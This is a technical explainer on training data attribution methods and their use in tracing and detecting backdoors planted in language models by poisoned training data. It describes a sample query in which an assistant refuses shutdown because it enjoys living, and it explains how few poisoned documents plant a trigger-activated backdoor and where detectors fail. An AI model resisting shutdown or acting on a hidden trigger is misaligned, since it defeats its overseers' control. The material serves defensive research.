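| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
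| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The figures are probably low partly because the examples were chosen at random, and most random examples have hardly any effect. Koh and Liang tested the most influential ones, and Basu and colleagues also found better agreement for those. Even so, the first column is a serious problem for a developer who wants to know whether deleting some data will remove a behaviour from the next model. That model will be trained from scratch, and a good match to the PBRF doesn't show what the effect of the deletion would be then. The PBRF may well be good enough for listing suspicious examples to inspect, such as mislabelled ones, as Bae and colleagues argue.

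In the experiments, wider networks had a smaller tangent error, as one would expect from the theory of very wide networks. Removing more examples at once made the error much larger.

### Language models with up to 52 billion parameters

Until 2023, the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to was an image model with 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC to apply them to language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as Koh and Liang's iterative method, and orders of magnitude faster when there were several behaviours to explain.

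The remaining obstacle was that calculating a gradient for every training sequence would take as much compute as pretraining the model. So for most of their experiments, Grosse and colleagues searched a sample of at least 10 million sequences. They also reused each gradient for many queries, where a query is a prompt and a response to explain.

In one query, a person asks an AI assistant whether it consents to being shut down, and the assistant refuses because it enjoys living and learning. For the smallest model, the most influential training sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer wants its crew to stay, and the next described a man trying to survive in a desert. English text had almost no influence on translated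 versions of two queries in the smallest model, but its influence increased steadily with model size.

Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread across many training sequences. For the eight queries they examined closely, no sequence scored above 1, the score at which one extra copy would multiply the probability of the response by about 2.7. They also found no clear case of the assistant copying a passage, apart from famous quotations. This suggests that searching for a single document responsible for a behaviour will often fail, at least for behaviour learned in pretraining.

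The more surprising result was that influence depended on word order. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much differently worded training sentences influenced the model's ability to complete it. Rewording made little difference as long as the office came before the name. With the name first, influence fell sharply, and deleting the office from the sentence then changed nothing, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Likewise, sequences with Chinese before English had far less influence on translating English into Chinese than the same text with English first.

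Grosse and colleagues suggest this happens because a network uses its lower layers to represent words it has already read and its upper layers to work out the details of the next word, so a fact learned in one role doesn't automatically carry over to the other. But they warn that the result concerns influence functions, which are local, and that full training might connect the two orders in ways the formula misses.

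The same caution applies to the finding about abstraction. Retraining would have taken too much compute, so they compared their estimates with the PBRF, using models of up to 810 million parameters. They also left out sequences whose influence came from only a handful of words. These sequences often looked irrelevant, but they didn't know whether the scores were errors. They studied only pretraining and only part of each network's weights. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the approach to models trained in several stages, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning.

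### A distribution of training runs

Bae and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by changing the question. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) returns to the effect of removing an example, but no longer assumes that removal has one definite result. Since training is random, a dataset determines a probability distribution over trained models, and each run draws one model from it. Attribution should then predict how removing an example changes that distribution.

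Removing a training example can change the spread of a measurement across training runs as well as its average. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one data point whose removal shifted the average prediction most. Removing another point barely shifted the average but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, which a method that measures only averages would not detect.

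They justify influence functions by way of a more direct method, unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of extra weight through every step of training. Let $r_t$ be the sensitivity of the parameters to $\epsilon$ after $t$ steps. If each step uses the full dataset, with learning rate $\eta$, then

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,r_t - \eta\,\nabla\ell(z,w_t)$$

For the four numbers, with $w$ at its optimum and $\eta = 0.1$, this becomes $r_{t+1} = 0.6\,r_t + 0.6$. Starting from zero, the sensitivity rises through 0.6, 0.96, 1.176 and so on, and converges to 1.5, the value the influence function gives.

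Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that a similar result holds in general, including when each step uses a random batch. If the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and the run settles into a local minimum, the sensitivity converges to the influence function, plus a part along the flat directions that depends on the history of the run. The theorem has further conditions, such as that the example's gradient has no component along the flat directions, but it doesn't require a convex loss or a unique optimum. Different runs can end in different minima, and shifting each finished model by its own influence estimate gives approximately the distribution of models that training without the example would have produced.

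A second theorem gives a similar result for models drawn from a distribution much like the posterior of singular learning theory, in the limit where that distribution concentrates on the lowest loss. The Bayesian influence function is also based on that posterior, but it does not require an inverse Hessian.

This is a better foundation than the original derivation, but it is less clear how far it supports using influence functions on large language models, because developers usually stop training such models well before they settle into a minimum. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the two methods came to agree late in training, with a correlation of about 0.9, and the part along the flat directions hardly mattered. In the conference version of the paper, Mlodozeniec and colleagues also applied the distributional approach at a larger scale, using it to improve the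 choice of which training examples to drop for vision transformers.

The distributional view also changes how to interpret the failures that Basu and colleagues found. Suppose that removing an example shifts the average of some measurement by a tenth of its standard deviation between runs. Detecting that shift at twice its standard error would take about 800 training runs with the example and 800 without. Comparing single runs would show almost no correlation between predicted and measured effects, even if the predictions were perfect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that removing one example is a valid but noisy test.

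### Removing whole groups

Removing many examples at once makes the effect easier to see, but the formula is accurate only for small changes. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes a check of this kind on a language model with 67 million parameters, using 270 models trained with different groups of data removed. Even that many runs do not establish that the scores predict how large the effect of retraining will be. Redundancy is another problem. If a model learns a rule from a hundred sentences, removing any one of them may change nothing, so each could get a low score even though together they are the cause.

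Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues ran a stricter test in *Under the Influence* (2026). They trained small language models with and without every sentence containing a particular grammatical construction or fact, to confirm that the models learned it from those sentences. Then they checked whether three kinds of influence estimate, one of them based on K-FAC, ranked those sentences highly. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the construction or fact, and the results varied with the method, the size of the model and what it had learned. In earlier work they cite, on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30 to 55% of cases.

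Part of the trouble may be using a test sentence's loss as $\phi$. The loss depends on the sentence's topic, style and vocabulary as well as the property under study, so a training example can score highly by sharing any one of them. Sindlinger and colleagues try to cancel out the other features by comparing each training example's influence on a correct sentence with its influence on an incorrect one that differs only in the property. They also cite research in which a $\phi$ that directly measured a specific trait identified the relevant training examples more reliably than the loss did.

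## Attribution methods derived from theories of training

Theories of deep learning suggest other ways to estimate a training example's influence. If a trained network behaves like a linear model in its parameters, as the neural tangent kernel describes, attribution becomes a regression problem with a long-established solution. If training behaves like sampling from a posterior, as singular learning theory assumes, influence is a covariance and can be estimated without inverting a Hessian. Some newer methods need neither assumption because they differentiate through the training run.

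### Scoring a method by retraining

To compare these methods, researchers need a common retraining test that removes many examples at once. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the version that later papers adopted, the linear datamodeling score:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and record the property of interest $\phi$, such as the loss on a test example.
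2. Predict $\phi$ for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
3. Rank the subsets by their real values and by their predicted values, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.
4. Average the result over many test examples.

A score of 1 means the method ranked every subset correctly, and a score of 0 means it did no better than guessing. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each with half of the data, and trained five models on each to average out the randomness of training.

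The model fitted to 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows that the score depends only on the order of the predicted changes. There are six ways to remove two of the four numbers. If $\phi$ is $w$ itself, the influence function predicts exactly half of the true change in all six cases, so the order is correct and the score is 1. If $\phi$ is the loss on a new value of 5, the score falls to 0.77, although the influence function is still the exact derivative. The formula predicts that removing the 1 and the 2 will lower this loss by 1.25, but the removal moves $w$ from 4 to 6.5, well past 5, and the loss rises.

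The score doesn't account for the size of the predictions, and it depends on how much data the testers remove. It also measures accuracy on random groups of examples, whereas someone investigating a misbehaving model mostly cares about the few examples at the top of the list. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also reports a more direct test. They removed the top-ranked examples for a correct answer and checked whether the retrained model got it wrong.

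### TRAK: treating the network as a regression

TRAK makes the neural tangent kernel's linear approximation around the trained parameters $w^*$ instead of the starting ones. For a classifier, it works like this:

1. Take as the output $f$ the log-odds of the correct answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and keep only the straight-line part of its dependence on the parameters. The network is now a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, whose inputs are the gradients $\nabla f$.
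2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shrink it from millions of numbers to far fewer. A classical result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, says that this approximately preserves the dot products between gradients, which are all the regression needs.
3. Apply a known formula for how much each example matters in a logistic regression. If $u(z)$ is the shrunken gradient for test example $z$, $u_i$ the one for training example $i$, $U$ the matrix of all the $u_i$, and $p_i$ the probability the model gives to the correct answer on example $i$, the score is

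$$\tau_i(z) = u(z)^\top (U^\top U)^{-1} u_i\,(1-p_i)$$

4. Repeat this for several models trained on random subsets of the data, and average.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount and set the smallest ones to exactly zero, since a prediction usually depends on only a few training examples.

With squared error, the residual replaces $1-p_i$. In the model of the four numbers, every gradient is 1, so $U^\top U = 4$. The 10 has a residual of 6, so its score is $6/4 = 1.5$, which matches the classical answer.

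Park and colleagues tested TRAK on image classifiers and on BERT, an early language model. TRAK was about as accurate as fitting the attribution scores directly to the results of thousands of training runs, and it used less than a hundredth of the compute on average.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from the theory. Park and colleagues relied on earlier work suggesting that the linear description is fairly accurate in real networks. They also point out that step 3 follows from the ordinary influence function with the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) classifies TRAK as a variant of the influence function for this or a similar reason. The averaging in step 4 probably matters too. In a later comparison that used a single trained model, TRAK scored consistently below EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse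 and colleagues used on large language models.

### The Bayesian influence function

That comparison comes from Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, who start from a posterior instead of a single set of parameters. Give each training example $k$ a weight $\beta_k$, normally 1, and let the posterior be proportional to $\exp(-\sum_k \beta_k \ell_k(w))$, where $\ell_k$ is the loss on example $k$. Raising $\beta_i$ a little makes settings with a high loss on example $i$ less likely. Differentiating the average of $\phi$ gives

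$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]}{\partial \beta_i} = -\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_i\,\phi] - \mathbb{E}[\ell_i]\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]\big) = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \phi)$$

The second term appears because the probabilities must still add up to one. If parameter settings that do well on the training example also tend to do well on the test example, then giving the training example more weight should improve performance on the test example.

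For the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, the posterior is a bell curve with mean 4 and variance 1/4. Write $w = 4 + d$. The loss on the 10 is then

$$\tfrac12(d-6)^2 = \tfrac12 d^2 - 6d + 18$$

Only the middle term covaries with $w$, because $d^2$ is the same on both sides of the mean. The covariance is therefore $-6 \times \tfrac14 = -1.5$, so the Bayesian influence function is +1.5 per unit of added weight, which is exactly the classical value.

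The classical and Bayesian influences already differ slightly if $\phi$ is the loss on a new value of 5. The classical influence of the 10 is −1.5, and the Bayesian influence is about −1.53. The extra 1/32 arises because giving the 10 more weight narrows the posterior as well as moving it, and a narrower posterior has a lower average loss. With $n$ examples, the main term shrinks like $1/n$ and the extra term like $1/n^2$, so the difference vanishes as the data grow, provided the loss has a single minimum and curves upward in every direction there.

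Neural networks don't have such a minimum. If the total loss near the trained parameter is $w^4$, the curvature at the minimum is zero and the classical formula divides by zero. The posterior still has a finite width, so the covariance is finite. Where the loss is completely flat, as with the two parameters that matter only through their sum, samples could drift without limit. Kreer and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty, $\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2$, which keeps the samples near the trained parameters. In the two-parameter model, $\gamma = 0.01$ gives 1.498, the same as damping with $\lambda = 0.01$. On a real loss surface the two can differ, because the covariance also depends on changes in curvature and asymmetries that the Hessian at one point doesn't capture.

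Kreer and colleagues estimate the covariance by Langevin sampling. Starting from the trained network, they repeatedly take a small gradient step with added noise and a pull back towards $w^*$. After each step they record the loss on every training and test example of interest. The influence of a training example on a test example is the negative of the covariance between their recorded losses. For one image classifier they needed only 400 draws.

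The weak point is the sampling, partly because nobody has a good rule for choosing $\gamma$ or the "temperature", which sets how far the samples spread. Both help define the posterior. The usual guarantees that Langevin sampling reaches the right distribution also may not hold for neural networks. So when the Bayesian and classical estimates disagree, it is hard to know which is wrong. For a photograph of a lemon, for instance, the Bayesian method estimated that training images of oranges helped, while EK-FAC estimated that they hurt. Kreer and colleagues suspect both are right, since oranges may teach a network about fruit in general while making lemons harder to pick out, but they have not tested this.

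### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolled differentiation, the step-by-step calculation that Mlodozeniec and colleagues used to justify influence functions, is also an attribution method. It doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, and it can account for the optimiser and the order of the data. Memory limits its use, because the calculation runs backwards from the end of training and needs the parameters from every step. As of 2024, no one had applied it exactly to a model with more than 300,000 parameters, according to Bae and colleagues.

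Their own method, SOURCE, saves memory by dividing the run into segments and treating the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each one. They used six checkpoints. If a segment has $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, then in a direction with curvature $\sigma$ it multiplies the example's gradient by

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

This quantity is close to $1/\sigma$ when the loss curves steeply, as in the influence function, and close to $\eta K$ when the loss is nearly flat, because the parameters had limited time to move. Damping with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$ has much the same effect, which gives a reason for damping and a way to calculate $\lambda$, which people otherwise choose by hand.

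Later segments of training partly undo the effect of earlier ones, leaving a fraction $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$ of it. If $\eta K\sigma$ is 2 during fine-tuning, about 14% of a pretraining example's effect in that direction survives. An ordinary influence function cannot represent this decay, because it treats the final model as optimal for all the data at once. In tests on models of up to 120 million parameters, SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for models trained in stages or stopped early.

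In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) dropped the approximation and computed the exact derivative of one model's behaviour with respect to the weight of every training example. They used REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which avoids the memory problem by keeping only a few past states at a time. The number of states it keeps grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

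MAGIC also fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the same dataset always produces the same model. It therefore predicts what this particular run would have produced without some of the data, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC are better suited to predicting the average over many runs. Some of MAGIC's advantage in the tests may come from this difference. A developer who plans to train the next model with different starting parameters or a different data order would need to average MAGIC's scores over several runs, which multiplies the computation.

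MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data weights change the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom often worked around this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but then the method can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

### Accuracy, compute and memory

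The most recent scores come from *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), which tries to reduce the computation needed for exact differentiation. MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each test example. But the derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives, so one pass can also score any weighted mixture of test examples. The paper's method, SPELL, chooses the mixtures and reconstructs the individual scores from the mixtures' scores.

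| Method | Model | Data removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | ResNet-9 image classifier, 10 million parameters | 1% | 0.91 |
| MAGIC | the same | 5% | 0.78 |
| SPELL, 100 passes for 500 test examples | the same | 1% | 0.45 |
| MAGIC | GPT-2-style language model, 92 million, fine-tuning | 1% | 0.995 |
| SPELL, 100 passes for 500 test examples | the same | 1% | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | Gemma language model, 2 billion, fine-tuning | 1% | 0.97 |
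| EK-FAC | Pythia language model, 14 million, fine-tuning | 50% | 0.22 |
| Dot product of gradients | the same | 50% | 0.20 |
| Bayesian influence function | the same | 50% | 0.11 |

The Gemma result is from Ilyas and Engstrom, and the Pythia results are from Kreer and colleagues. The Pythia scores aren't directly comparable with the others, because removing half of the data is a much harder test than removing 1%. But Ilyas and Engstrom also ran TRAK and EK-FAC on their own tests. On a ResNet-9, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the existing methods only about 0.25. On Gemma, the existing methods did no better than guessing.

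MAGIC's best results are all for fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues removed 5% of the data instead of 1%, the score hardly changed on the 92-million-parameter model but dropped noticeably on the image classifier. This fits the evidence that fine-tuning a language model stays close to the linear description, since a tangent would then remain accurate when more data is removed. Nobody has shown similar accuracy for pretraining a large language model.

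On Pythia, the Bayesian influence function scored 0.11, half as much as EK-FAC and less than a plain dot product of gradients, which uses no information about curvature. That was its best result from a wide search over settings. Kreer and colleagues blame the sampling and expect better samplers to close the gap. On a ResNet-9 with 2 million parameters, the Bayesian influence function roughly matched EK-FAC, doing slightly better with small datasets and slightly worse with large ones, but took about five times as long. Both methods' scores also varied a lot between random seeds.

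The Bayesian method's advantage is speed on large models. On the largest Pythia models timed, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for 18 prompts and 400 training sequences. The experiments included no retraining at that size, so nobody has checked the method's accuracy on the models where it has this speed advantage. The method also gives the influence of every token on every other with no extra computation. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it linked words with their translations and "3" with "three".

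How much compute each method needs depends mainly on the number of questions:

- MAGIC takes 3 to 5 times the compute of training the model, for each test example. On a small image classifier with one test example, it was 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK or EK-FAC. For 500 test examples it would take as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.
- EK-FAC has a large initial cost, which people can spread over many questions. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, its stored matrices took up 41 GiB.
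- SOURCE multiplies the cost of EK-FAC by the number of checkpoints, so by six in the version Bae and colleagues tested.
- TRAK needs several trained models and a stored, shrunken gradient for each training example. TrackStar, a later method along similar lines, covers the whole pretraining data of an 8-billion-parameter model, but its index can take up to 87 terabytes.
- The Bayesian influence function stores little more than lists of losses, but each draw requires running all the training and test examples through the network again.

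Exact differentiation looks like the best choice for a developer who needs to explain one bad behaviour in a fine-tuned model. For many behaviours, or for pretraining data, only the less accurate methods are practical. Exact differentiation is the most accurate method and also relies least on any theory of what networks learn. It needs calculus, a memory-saving technique and a smooth training procedure.

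### Influence that changes during training

Singular learning theory makes a further prediction, that an example can help at one stage of training and hurt at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, derive it by supposing that the posterior is moving from an old solution to a new one. Let $\pi$ be the share of the posterior still on the old solution, and $\Delta_i$ the amount by which the average loss on example $i$ is higher there than on the new one. Then

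$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j) = C + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

where $C$ is the average covariance within each solution. The last term is largest when the posterior is evenly split.

For example, suppose $C = 0.3$, so that example $i$ normally helps with example $j$. The new solution lowers the loss on $i$ by 2 but raises the loss on $j$ by 1. Halfway through the transition, the last term is $0.25 \times 2 \times (-1) = -0.5$, so the covariance is $-0.2$, and for a while putting more weight on $i$ makes the model worse at $j$.

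Lee and colleagues checked this in a two-layer linear network that learned the features of various animals and plants. It learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. The dog example helped the network learn about sparrows in the first stage and hindered it in the second. Retraining without the dog example produced the same pattern. When they left out an example for only a short period, the losses changed most if its influence peaked during that period.

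This makes unrolled scores harder to interpret, because they add up an example's effects over the whole run. An example that helped early and hurt later might score close to zero. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, that total may still be the right measure of what deleting the example from the entire run would do. But it would mislead someone trying to learn whether the example ever mattered, or when to add it.

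Lee and colleagues found that very early in training, learning opening brackets and similar marks helped the Pythia language models with closing ones, and vice versa, but this began to hurt as the models learned to tell them apart. The researchers also tracked induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The influence between tokens in such patterns began to grow after about 128 training steps and peaked around step 30,000, which matches earlier findings about when Pythia learns induction. In a separate experiment, they gave these patterns extra weight just as the part of the network responsible for induction began to form. That part formed considerably faster than when they added the weight earlier.

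## Tracing a backdoor to the poisoned training examples

Poisoned data should be the easiest case for attribution methods. A small set of examples causes the behaviour, and in an experiment the researchers know which ones because they planted them. The threat is also realistic, since developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can post.

### How a few documents plant a backdoor

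To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds training examples in which a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, always appears with the behaviour the attacker wants. Gradient descent lowers the loss on these examples as it does on any others, so the model learns to produce that behaviour when the trigger appears. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests miss the backdoor.

A large training set may not dilute the poison, and the model of the four numbers shows why. With a second parameter $v$, the model's output is $w + tv$, where $t$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The clean examples 1, 2, 3 and 10 contain no trigger, so they hold $w$ at 4 but do not affect $v$. The poisoned examples pair the trigger with the value 20. If each one moves $v$ a tenth of the remaining distance, the output on triggered inputs has gone 65% of the way from 4 to 20 after 10 poisoned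 examples, and more than 99% after 50. These figures would be the same with four million clean examples, because those would not affect $v$ either.

A real network has no separate parameter for the trigger, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported a similar pattern in language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

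Fine-tuning gave the same result. When Souly and colleagues raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones. They also found that an attack needed more poisoned examples if many of them fell in the same batch. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on the poison, which is how $v$ behaves in the small model. The small model is too pessimistic about further training on clean data. Such training would never change $v$, but in one of their experiments it slowly weakened a backdoor.

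Gibberish is easy to teach, and Anthropic cautions that nobody knows whether the same number of poisoned examples would suffice for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The study also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a more harmful backdoor can survive such training, and more reliably in larger models. But in their main experiments they poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, a far larger share than in Anthropic's study.

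### A trace, step by step

Suppose someone notices that an image classifier has taken a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. A developer who still has the training data can investigate like this:

1. Confirm the bad output and choose the property $\phi$ to explain, usually the model's loss on that output.
2. Score every training example for its influence on $\phi$.
3. Inspect the top of the ranking for something the examples share, such as an odd patch in the corner or a wrong label.
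4. Remove the suspects.
5. Retrain without them.
6. Test again, both on inputs like the one that failed and on ordinary ones.

The last two steps are needed because finding strange examples doesn't show that they caused the behaviour. Retraining without them shows whether they did, and testing the retrained model on ordinary inputs shows how much useful data the developer removed along with them.

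Nearly all the poisoned examples have to be removed. Suppose the small model had two poisoned examples and fitted them exactly, with $v = 16$. Removing one changes nothing, because the model must still output 20 to fit the other. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments on image classifiers with a similar result. Removing a random half of the poisoned images and retraining left a fairly simple backdoor in place, while removing all of them got rid of it.

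The scoring can also fail, because the model fits the two poisoned examples exactly, which gives both zero influence, and the investigator would overlook them. Real networks rarely fit examples exactly, so the scores are usually small rather than zero. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) describes this as a penalty on examples with low loss, and reports that rescaling the scores to correct for it often improved the estimates tenfold or more.

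Li and colleagues tested the whole procedure on image classifiers, starting from a single misclassified image. They poisoned between 125 and 500 of the 50,000 training images. EK-FAC found only a few of the poisoned images and flagged many clean ones, so the retrained model kept the fault and lost accuracy.

To solve this, Li and colleagues looked at how the scores change when the misclassified image or its label is changed. They gave the image a random label, blurred, rotated or recoloured it, and recalculated the influence of every training image. These changes break the connection between the image and the poison, so the scores of the poisoned images fell almost every time, while those of clean images mostly moved little or in no consistent direction. The researchers flagged the images whose scores fell sharply under nearly all of the changes. Across three kinds of attack, this removed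 the poison's effect more successfully than the five other detection methods they tried, including EK-FAC and TRAK used in the ordinary way.

Retraining from scratch also worked well when some clean examples were wrongly flagged as poisoned. Some methods that need less compute, which adjust the trained model to make it forget the flagged examples, lost a lot of accuracy when many of those examples were clean. This matters for large language models because retraining is the most expensive step for a developer.

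### When clean and poisoned examples look alike

Gradient-based attribution worked less well on language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, took 5,000 ordinary instruction examples and poisoned 5% of them by adding a trigger to the instruction and changing the tone of the response. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on this data. The backdoor worked on at least 99% of new prompts that contained the trigger. They then took individual bad responses and used several attribution methods to rank the training examples.

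Precision is the share of the top-ranked examples that were poisoned, and a random ranking would score 5%. The table gives the precision of the top 100 examples for one of the models, Llama-2-7B. For comparison, it includes a second experiment, in which the 250 planted examples were harmful requests with compliant answers.

| Method | Harmful requests | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 5.6% | 5.3% |
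| TracIn, which takes dot products of gradients | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| LESS, which compares the directions of gradients | 42.5% | 8.5% |
| RepT, the method the paper proposes | 99.6% | 99.9% |

The gradient methods did barely better than chance at tracing the backdoor to the poisoned examples. LESS did much better at finding the harmful requests, whose entire content differs from that of ordinary instructions. The poisoned examples in the backdoor experiment differed from ordinary instructions only in the trigger and the tone of the answer.

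A calculation with invented numbers shows why that is a problem. Suppose each example's gradient has a part of length 10 that comes from its ordinary content. In poisoned examples and the bad response under investigation, the trigger adds a part of length 1, perpendicular to the rest. If a poisoned example is on a different subject from the bad response, and their content parts have a cosine similarity of 0.1, the dot product of their gradients is $10 \times 10 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 1 = 11$. A clean example on a related subject, with a cosine similarity of 0.3, gets $10 \times 10 \times 0.3 = 30$. The clean example ranks higher because the ranking mostly reflects the subject rather than the trigger the investigator is looking for.

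Response length adds more noise. A gradient averages over the tokens in the response, so short responses tend to have larger gradients and get extreme scores just because they are short. LESS corrects for this by comparing only the directions of gradients, but the trigger's part of the gradient is still small.

Plain gradients do better if the planted examples share something specific with the bad output. In a third experiment, 100 of 1,000 examples gave a wrong chemical symbol for silver. Between 76% and 98% of the influence function's ten highest-ranked examples were among those 100, depending on the model. The ranking was much less accurate further down the list.

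RepT looks at the network's internal activity instead of its parameters. For each example it records two things at one chosen layer:

- the internal state at the last token of the prompt, when the model has read everything, including any trigger;
- the gradient of the loss with respect to the internal state at the first token of the response, which describes how that state would have to change to make the response more likely.

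RepT joins the two lists of numbers and ranks training examples by their cosine similarity to the bad response. On all three models, at least 99.7% of the top 250 examples were poisoned. Since there were 250 poisoned examples in total, deleting the top 250 would have left fewer than one on average. An investigator would not know how many examples were poisoned, and so would not know where to stop deleting. On the harmful requests, RepT took about 22 minutes, compared with 20 hours for the influence function.

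These are excellent results on a fairly easy version of the problem. The trigger was always the same token in the same place, so anyone who knew it could have found every poisoned example with a text search. RepT doesn't require the investigator to know the trigger. But it measures similarity, and a similar example isn't necessarily a cause, so the retraining test is still necessary. Li, Zhao and colleagues took their inspiration for the method from experiments that control a model's behaviour by changing its internal states, not from a theory of training.

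### What a trace needs

A trace can't begin until somebody has seen a bad output or knows the trigger. A well-made backdoor might never fire in testing, and then the developer has no bad output to trace. The developer also needs the training data, which a company often lacks when it builds on a model that someone else trained.

The cause also has to be concentrated enough to remove. Poisoned examples usually are, because the attacker wrote them all to teach the same connection. Most behaviour is different, and Grosse and colleagues found influence spread over many training sequences. (Gradient methods can still pick up some harmful data that no attacker planted, as Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) found in *Follow the Gradient*.)

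### Detecting a backdoor without the training data

Singular learning theory has contributed a method for defenders who don't have the training data. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) ask whether examples the defender trusts can explain what the model just did. The defender needs the model's weights and a small set of inputs that the model is known to handle normally.

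The calculation adapts the Bayesian influence function, using trusted examples in place of training examples. The right answer for the new input may be unknown, so the calculation uses the model's own answer instead. If the loss on the new input rises and falls with the losses on trusted examples across the sampled parameter settings, the model is probably handling the new input in the same way as the trusted examples. The method flags the output if the loss on the new input varies independently of the others.

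In the small model, changing $v$ affects only the loss on triggered inputs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that real backdoors must behave in roughly the same way. A backdoor that relied on directions where the ordinary loss curves steeply would damage ordinary performance and be noticed, so it has to use the flat directions, where parameters can move without affecting normal behaviour. In a real network the separation is only partial, and their theory sets out how much overlap there can be before detection fails.

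They tested the method on image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets, with 5% of the training data poisoned. To compare it with other defences they used a rating that combines the fall in the attack's success rate with any fall in ordinary accuracy:

$$\text{rating} = \tfrac12\,(1 + \text{fall in attack success} - \text{fall in accuracy})$$

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. The new method averaged 0.93, which is what a defence would score if it cut the attack's success from 100% to 10% while lowering accuracy by 4 percentage points. The next best defence averaged 0.83. The scores are somewhat too high for methods that flag individual inputs, because the researchers picked the threshold that gave each one its highest score, while a defender who has never seen the backdoor would have to guess the threshold.

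On language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, the method's AUROC was 0.98 or higher in every test. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. The other detectors all look for unusual internal activity. Their hardest case was a trigger that depended on the prompt's meaning, in this case whether a short biography described a software engineer. The best of them scored 0.76 on it, while the method scored 0.98. On a model trained to make its internal activity look normal, the method scored 1.00 and the best alternative scored 0.91.

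The new method's advantage nearly disappears when fewer examples are poisoned. When only 0.1% of the image data was poisoned, its rating was 0.63 and the best alternative's was 0.59, neither far above the rating for doing nothing. Even 0.1% is hundreds of times the share of poisoned text in the training data of the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, although language models may behave differently.

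The sampling also takes more computation than checking internal activity, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a monitor that needs little computation, then running their method on whatever it flags. The trusted examples needn't be perfectly clean, since performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of them contained the trigger.

The method flags an output but doesn't identify the training examples that caused it. A defender can block the flagged output. A developer who has the training data can also start a trace from it, so no one has to notice the bad behaviour first.

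### Searching for the trigger

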